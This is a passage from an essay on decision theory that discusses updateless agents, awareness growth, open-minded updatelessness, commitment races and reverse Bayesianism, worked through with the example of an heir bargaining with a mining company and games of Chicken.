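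A value hypothesis could have the same effect as the lizards. Reflection is worth 4 units to the heir when she can act on it through a conditional policy. Suppose she also gives 1 percent probability to the hypothesis that never letting reflection change her conduct is worth 1,000 units, even if her other values turned out to be the true ones. Ignoring her reflection is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units by her prior, while using it is worth 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. She would therefore commit to ignoring it, and might still demand water for a farm after ten years of reflection had made her certain that she loves the wild river.

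Demski imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent acts against its evidence only when it has a good reason to. Demski replies that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good. The critic answers that an agent must trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski thinks this holds only when the agent can write out the alternatives in full. Alice can believe that Bob's opinions are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can believe the same of her own later opinions. To plan for all of these opinions, she would have to fit them all inside her current beliefs, and they may be too large.

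That answer is persuasive for agents with limited computation, which includes all real ones. A reader of the essay compared the problem to avoiding irreversible mistakes. An agent that wants to avoid them has to rely on its prior about which actions are safe, so it never discovers some of its opportunities. Demski suggests that an agent should eventually act on any particular fact it has learned, which would require it to revise the prior it chooses from, but he doesn't insist that rationality requires this.

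### Planning for values one cannot yet imagine

The heir can't say what q is the probability of, so her estimate of it may seem meaningless. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on many life-changing decisions for a similar reason. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent is like until she is one, so she can't say how much it would be worth to her. Paul calls such experiences transformative.

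Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that such changes are radical but think rational choice is still possible. They treat the changes as *awareness growth*, in which a person becomes aware of possibilities she hadn't considered, as well as learning which of the known ones is true. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness she hadn't known existed, or realize that how much she enjoys company depends partly on how sociable her child is.

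Someone who expects this can add a catch-all, labelled "??", to her list of possibilities to cover whatever she has failed to think of. To value an outcome under the catch-all, she asks how a more aware but otherwise identical version of herself would judge it. If she isn't sure, she averages the judgments she thinks that version might make, weighting each by its probability.

The heir could use this method to check her assumption that A and B would be worthless if she discovered something new. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her more aware self would value the committed demand at 8 or at nothing. Its expected value under the catch-all is then 4. Committing to A now yields 6(1 − q) + 4q, so waiting is better only when q exceeds 1/2, up from 1/6. For the conditional commitment, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

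These estimates need evidence, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking for it in similar past decisions. Simon Grant and John Quiggin had proposed a rule of this kind for environmental interventions, where surprises sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson can vary with the type of decision. In a change of career, for example, surprises might be moderately good or moderately bad. The heir could ask people who have moved to remote valleys how often they ended up wanting something they had never considered. If most of them did, she should be wary of committing to a short list.

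She can use this method to decide whether to commit, but not to work out what the missing clause should say. She might correctly estimate that there is a 40 percent chance she will want something new, and that it will matter a lot to her, and still not know to ask the company to turn off its floodlights. A bargainer has to name specific terms, whereas a prospective parent can act on an estimate because she only has to choose whether to have a child.

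Steele and Stefánsson also limit their principle to changes in which the person becomes more aware and doesn't otherwise become worse at judging. They admit that the principle may rarely apply in full, since the person has to be able to think of the evaluations she might come to make. If ten years in the valley gave the heir different values without her learning anything about the ones she already had, she would have no obvious reason to defer to the person she became.

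In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Richard Pettigrew considers people who expect their choices to change what they value. He suggests that such a person should think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and decide on behalf of all of them. She should give some weight to her future selves because her choice affects them, and perhaps some to past selves who made sacrifices for her. How much weight each gets is partly up to her, and she may be allowed to favour her present self a little.

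Suppose the heir knows that she wants to farm now, but expects the valley to make her love wild rivers. Let w be the weight she gives her later self. Committing to A is worth 10 to her present self and 2 to her later self, or 10 − 8w overall. The conditional policy, which leaves the choice to her later self, is worth 2 to her present self and 10 to her later self, or 2 + 8w overall. It is better than committing to A only if w is above one-half. Waiting halves the value of the conditional policy to 1 + 4w, which is better than committing to A only if w is above three-quarters. So if she favours her present self even slightly, she should commit to A and ignore what she will come to want. The 4 units she seemed to lose by committing early were a loss only if we assume that reflection would show her what she had valued all along.

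## Commitments that are revised as the agent thinks of more

Suppose the heir commits to "A or B" and then finds that she cares most about the night sky, which her policy doesn't mention. She could keep demanding A or B. She could also drop the policy and ask for whatever now looks best, but a company that foresaw this would never have taken the policy seriously. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose a third option. When an agent thinks of a possibility it had missed, it asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of that possibility then. It then follows the policy it would have chosen under that prior.

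### A new prior instead of an update

Conditionalising can't add a possibility that the agent hadn't thought of. If the heir was certain that she would turn out to love either farming or the wild river, she gave everything else a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. She has to write a new prior that includes the new possibility.

The new prior is how likely she should have thought it, when she first committed, that she really loves the night sky. She sets it using her present judgment but ignores what she has since observed about whether she does love it. So she changes the list without updating on which item is true. Meacham's rule, which ranks strategies by reconstructed initial credences, could accommodate this if an agent may revise its view of what those credences should have been.

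Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. They think this is clearly undesirable when the prior left out something important. Keeping to the plan can also leave the agent without instructions, as when a player learns of a rule that forbids the move she had planned. An open-minded agent can still choose only among policies that fit what it has already done, so the heir can't switch to a policy of keeping the winter flow if she has already sold it.

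### Alice and the driver who always dares

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent dares if he predicts that she would swerve in response, and otherwise swerves. A second type dares whatever she does. They call him "crazy", but he might have committed to daring because of some idea of fairness that Alice has never considered.

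Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and gives the second a prior probability of p. If her policy is always to dare, she gets 0 against a normal opponent and −10 against the second type, so she expects −10p. If her policy is to swerve when she sees her opponent dare, both types will dare and she gets −1. She should therefore swerve if p is greater than 1/10.

Suppose she has never thought of the second type. She plans to dare and expects every opponent to swerve. Then her opponent dares, which is impossible under her model, and she realizes that some drivers might always dare. She has to decide what p should have been. If she splits her credence evenly between the types she can name, p is ½ and she swerves. Macé and colleagues offer that method only as an unrealistic illustration. She would do better to think about the processes that produce opponents, such as evolution, and how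 often they produce ones who always dare.

Suppose she settles on 1/20. By her revised prior, daring then has an expected value of −0.5, compared with −1 for swerving, so she keeps daring and crashes. She can foresee the crash, because a normal opponent would have predicted that she would dare and swerved. An updateful agent would swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. An open-minded agent accepts the crash because it judges the policy as of the start of the game, when stubborn drivers should have seemed rare.

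### How a normal opponent can take advantage

If p should have been 1/5, Alice swerves when she sees her opponent dare. A normal opponent can predict this, and he knows that she will think of stubborn drivers only if he dares. He therefore dares, and Alice loses 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary could do best by making the agent aware of more, and the agent's revised policy would then do worse against that adversary than its old policy. They describe a second version of open-mindedness that avoids this. The agent revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it had found acceptable before.

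| Version | Against a normal opponent | Against one who always dares | Expected value if p = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal by the revised prior | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |

Alice can't have both properties because she must respond the same way to every driver who dares. If she swerves, normal opponents will dare in order to make her swerve, but if she dares, she will crash into the stubborn ones. The conflict disappears when p is below 1/10, since she should then dare under either version.

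Macé and colleagues prefer the first version and think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice believes that p should have been 1/5, she expects to lose an extra unit on average by refusing to swerve. Normal opponents can take advantage of her swerving because stubborn drivers exist, and they would have done so just as much if she had known about both types from the start, since she would still have swerved.

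That argument is convincing when p is well above the threshold. If p is 0.11, though, swerving improves her expected value by only 0.1, and she gives way to the 89 percent of possible opponents who are normal. A small mistake in her revised prior would be enough to make swerving the wrong policy.

A reader of the essay objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice suspects her model is incomplete, she can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis before she commits. Macé and colleagues agreed that she should and that this might prevent some bad commitments. But once she can describe the driver she had missed, she still has to choose whether to judge her commitment by her old prior or by a more aware one.

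### Racing to shape what others think of

Kokotajlo doubted that agents can escape the commitment race by being open-minded, that is, by revising their priors as they think of more. If every agent does this, one can commit to something outrageous that the others have never considered. The others will then add such behaviour to their priors, perhaps with a lot of weight, and may find that the best commitment they could have made was to give way. Agents would therefore race to make outrageous commitments. Kokotajlo thought it was probably harder to change someone's reconstructed prior than to change an updateful agent's beliefs, because behaviour that the prior already covers doesn't change it. But he expected this to solve only part of the problem.

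Macé and colleagues replied that the agents would be no worse off than if they had been fully aware from the start. Kokotajlo answered that one could say the same of a person who gives in to ordinary threats. She would have wanted to give in even if she had known about the threat all along, but people can still exploit her. Macé and colleagues then clarified that they were comparing Alice with someone who knew she might face an opponent who would dare, not with someone who knew she would face one. On their account, rivals gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know before she committed.

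They also see a benefit that Kokotajlo's objection does not rule out. An agent may rush to commit because it thinks learning more would weaken its position. If it will later follow the policy that a more aware version of itself would have chosen, it has less reason to stop thinking.

But their reply assumes that the agent gives the right weight to what its rivals show it. Suppose the mining company insists on 90 units, and the heir realizes for the first time that some companies never back down. She puts the probability that this company is one of them at 1/2 and accepts 10 units. If she had also realized that such companies soon go bankrupt, she might have put the probability at 1/20 and held out. The company has no reason to mention bankruptcy. An agent whose rivals choose what it becomes aware of could end up with a worse policy than if it had become aware of nothing new.

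### Commitments with a waiting period

The Boomerang protocol lets agents withdraw their commitments for a limited time. An agent registers each commitment with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. An agent that committed later can make its decision depend on what an earlier agent decides, but the earlier agent normally can't make its decision depend on the later agent's.

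Suppose Alice and Bob play a game of Chicken. If both dare, they crash and each loses 100. If only one dares, that driver gains 10 and the one who swerves loses 20. Alice registers a commitment to dare, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has heard about hers. Without a delay, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can seal an instruction to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, and Alice can seal a decision to keep hers. She then gains 10 and he loses 20.

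They might also use the delay to find something better. Bob could offer to stop, declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1 unit, provided that she stops too. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1. This requires another rule that lets Bob allow Alice's decision to depend on his later one.

The drivers still race once, to register first. Bob might also refuse to back down so that people will fear him in future. Either driver could make a binding commitment elsewhere, so the protocol works only if nearly everyone uses the same authority. Like the heirs' pact, it should be easiest to agree on before the parties know whom it will favour. A month's delay would give the heir and the company time to notice that they had claimed more water than the river holds, but it wouldn't give the heir time to find out what she values.

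### Open-mindedness about values

Macé and colleagues ask whether agents should also be open-minded about their values, and leave the question for later work. An open-minded heir would treat a newly conceived value as Alice treats a newly conceived driver. The heir would ask how likely she should have thought she was to value the night sky when she committed to "A or B", and what she would have committed to if she had considered that value. She would probably have added a clause about floodlights, so she can now demand that the company turn them off. But a company that had heard only "A or B" made its plans without that clause, so she may get no more than if she had waited.

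A new value can also conflict with a term she has already fixed. Suppose she committed to refusing threats because she thought that losing the river would be a harm of 10. She then learns of a crayfish that lives nowhere else, and concludes that its survival matters to her more than anything. Under this hypothesis, losing the river is a harm of 400. Conceding costs her 2 under either hypothesis, and the company diverts the river from one in twenty of those who refuse. Suppose also that she has to give the same answer to threats whatever she turns out to value, and let w be the probability that the crayfish hypothesis should have had at the start. If she refuses, her expected loss is

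0.05 × (10(1 − w) + 400w) = 0.5 + 19.5w,

which is more than 2 if w is above 1/13.

A closed-minded heir keeps refusing. An updateful heir concedes once she is sure that she cares about the crayfish, because refusing has an expected loss of 20 by her present values. An open-minded heir concedes only if w should have been above 1/13. If it should have been 1/20, she keeps refusing and puts at risk what she now cares about most. So being open-minded about values would make her consider the crayfish in her policy, but the policy might still not protect them.

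The heir also has to decide which changes in her values count as awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish *expansion*, recognizing a further value that some variable might take, from *refinement*, recognizing a new variable. The crayfish expand the heir's list of things she might care about most. If she realizes that a "wild" river could mean one without dams or one without visitors, she has refined a hypothesis she already had, and the clause she wrote for it is now ambiguous.

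One possible test is to imagine describing the value to the heir on the day she committed. If it was already on her list, discovering that she holds it is an ordinary observation, and her policy already covers it. If it wasn't on the list, but she would have recognized it as something she might conclude after reflecting well, she has become aware of a value hypothesis she had missed. If she would have said that no reflection she approved of could lead there, the change looks more like a replacement of her values, which her earlier self had no reason to provide for.

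This test is hard to apply to values that a person can't appreciate from a description, as Paul believes is true of the values people gain by becoming parents. It also gives the earlier self a veto that the later self may think is undeserved. Alice doesn't have these problems, because she wants to avoid crashes both before and after she thinks of stubborn drivers. She can therefore treat the more aware prior as an improvement by that same standard. When the heir revises her values, her earlier and later selves may disagree about which standard to use.

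A rival could exploit this. The mining company might pay a naturalist to show the heir the crayfish, hoping she will become too frightened of losing the river to refuse threats. Everything the naturalist tells her could be true. The company could also pay for painting lessons, hoping she would come to care most about painting the valley, which requires only 10 units of water. It wouldn't pay anyone to show her a value that made her harder to pressure.

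She could refuse to revise her policy whenever the company gains from her discovery, as the unexploitable version would. But then, even if the crayfish really are what she cares about most, whether her policy took account of them would depend on who told her about them. She might do better to ask how much weight they would deserve if she had also heard about other things in the valley that might matter to her as much. The company would then have less influence over her policy by choosing what to tell her, but she would have to do some of the reflection she had hoped to postpone.

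### The mugger who keeps coming back

In Alice's game, the agent thinks of something new. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses an agent that keeps acting on an old prior even when nothing was missing from it. Demski's returning mugger tosses a fair coin once. If it lands one way, he asks the agent for $100 every week. If it lands the other way, he pays the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid him. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 a week.

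An updateless agent that loses the toss therefore still pays in the hundredth week. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to feel foolish by then, especially if the mugger used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some readers were happy to keep paying. Demski later accepted that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and thought Lizard World made the point better.

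Demski's condition of *eventual learning* would end the payments. Let P_t be the beliefs an agent would have at time t if it had updated on everything it had observed. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the prior P_f(t), where f(t) rises without limit. If f(t) equals t, the agent is updateful. If f(t) rises more slowly, the agent ignores recent observations when it chooses its policy but eventually takes each one into account.

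For example, an agent could always judge its policies by the beliefs it held a year ago. It would pay the mugger for 52 weeks and then stop. This would cost it $5,200 if it lost the toss and bring it $520,000 if it won, so before the toss the policy has an expected value of $257,400. If the mugger tossed a new coin each week, the agent would never stop paying, because each toss would be less than a year old when he asked.

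Before the toss, though, the agent would prefer to commit to paying for longer. Demski imagined a critic objecting that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski answered that there was no known proof that updateless agents would keep their own rule either, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself because of its ignorance. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* came later, but they assume a single prior throughout, so they don't settle the matter for an agent that has reason to doubt its prior.

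In bargaining, a rival can also wait out the delay. If the heir committed to refusing threats and then learned that she is a farmer who would do better to give in, a one-year delay would keep her refusing for a year. A company that knew this would wait until the year was over to threaten her.

Demski also considers an agent that pays only some of the time. Suppose the mugger will come five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth if it loses the toss and its final wealth if it wins. Geometric UDT uses this kind of bargain.

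| Payments | Wealth if it lost the toss | Wealth if it won | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. An agent that maximized expected wealth would pay all five times, and would have nothing left if it had lost the toss.

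### Being unsure which prior to endorse

Demski's case for revising the prior doesn't depend on the mugger. Suppose designers know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI system to pursue it, but still have to choose the system's prior. Demski's critic says they should use the human prior. A broader prior would make the system make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in, and one with too much information built in would rule out trades people would want the system to make.

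Nobody knows exactly what the human prior is. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the system could find out which is right. If it stays updateless about this and uses an even mixture of the two, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of the true prior. The critic agrees that the system should update on which candidate is correct. Demski replies that people are in the same position, because they too are still working out which prior they endorse. As they learn more about this, they should revise the prior they use to choose policies.

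A reader objected that an ordinary updateless system would already do this. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. The best policy according to the system's prior is to do the computation and open the right envelope, or to open neither if time is short. Demski accepted that this works in simple cases but said it fails when a hypothesis also assigns value to what the system does in worlds where that hypothesis is false, as in the second version of puppies and rainbows.

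Another reader doubted that an agent could know in advance that this kind of update is safe, since a rival might punish it for updating on which prior it endorses, just as for any other update. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaved reasonably if it did. That assumption may be acceptable when designers are studying one system on its own, but it is harder to accept in bargaining, where the company would want to persuade the heir that her old prior was a mistake.

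### When an agent would stop being open-minded

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions held: staying open-minded took more computation, the agent expected open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others responded differently to open-minded agents. Others might respond differently, for instance, because they can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which would make that policy a more effective commitment.

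All three could apply to the heir. Each time she thinks of a new value, she has to work out her policy again. She may worry that painting lessons would turn her into someone who is content with 10 units. The company can read a one-page policy but can't easily predict what she would decide after thinking of something that isn't in it.

An agent can't decide whether to ignore future discoveries by going through them one by one. Pettigrew points out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that a person who considers a particular way her awareness might grow has already become aware of it.

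### How far to revise the old probabilities

If she stays open-minded, she needs a way to set the new prior. The best-known proposal is economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism*. As Schipper describes it, an agent that becomes aware of new events keeps the relative likelihoods of the old ones. Suppose the heir thought she was 60 percent likely to love farming and 40 percent likely to love the wild river. If she now gives the night sky 20 percent, farming falls to 48 percent and the wild river to 32 percent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

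*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) extends the rule to someone who examines objects one at a time and expects to find new kinds. When she finds one, the relative likelihoods of the kinds she has already seen stay the same.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It therefore leaves both decisions open, because Alice's choice depends on whether p is above 1/10 and the heir's on whether w is above 1/13. Pettigrew gives a reason not to set this probability at zero. Suppose someone thinks that Jan must be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with equal probability. She will pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each possibility, and a winning bet pays £3. If Jan is one of these, the bettor breaks even. If Jan turns out to be a leftist, the bettor loses £3, and no outcome gives her a profit.

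Even the ratios may need to change. Pettigrew discusses an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, in which a visitor to Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The visitor thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so "it is Bob" and "it is a tenant" both have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. If the ratio between those two probabilities must stay 1 to 1, she can't give the other tenant any probability.

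A narrower rule avoids this by preserving only the ratios between the most specific possibilities that exclude one another. Pettigrew has a counterexample to that rule too. Someone gives a probability of one third to each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. She might reasonably give a quarter to each of the four positions, as she would have if she had known about them from the start. She now thinks Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although she thought the two equally likely before. Mahtani and, separately, Steele and Stefánsson also argue that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. When the heir realizes that she might care about crayfish, she may reasonably come to think that she is less likely to be a farmer than a lover of the wild river.

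The rule raises a further problem when a rival introduces the new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a party that offers contracts to another whose type it doesn't know, and that may become aware of new types. The other side may have raised those types on purpose, so simply adding them could conflict with what its incentives for doing so reveal. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to types that the more aware party can't rule out, and requires that party to give some probability to at least some of the new types. By the same reasoning, before giving much weight to companies that never back down, the heir would ask which kinds of company had a reason to tell her about them.

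Pettigrew doubts that any strict rule can settle how a person's credences should change when she becomes aware of a new possibility. When he extends six standard arguments for conditionalising to awareness growth, some place no limits on her new credences, while others require her to keep the old ones even when she has good reason to change them. He thinks her old credences should constrain her new ones only while they still reflect how she sees the world. They often stop doing so when she realizes that she would have started with different credences if she had known about the new possibility. She may then choose new starting credences and update them on all her evidence. An open-minded agent also goes back and chooses new starting credences, but it picks its policy before updating on the evidence.

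The change is usually local. Learning that Jan might be a leftist, for example, gives nobody a reason to rethink how many white rhinos remain. But Pettigrew holds that no norm governs when a person's credences should lose their authority. Two heirs with the same evidence could therefore hear about the same crayfish, and one might keep her old odds while the other started again, without either being irrational. A mining company that sent a naturalist into the valley couldn't be sure whether the heir it dealt with afterwards would keep her odds or start again.
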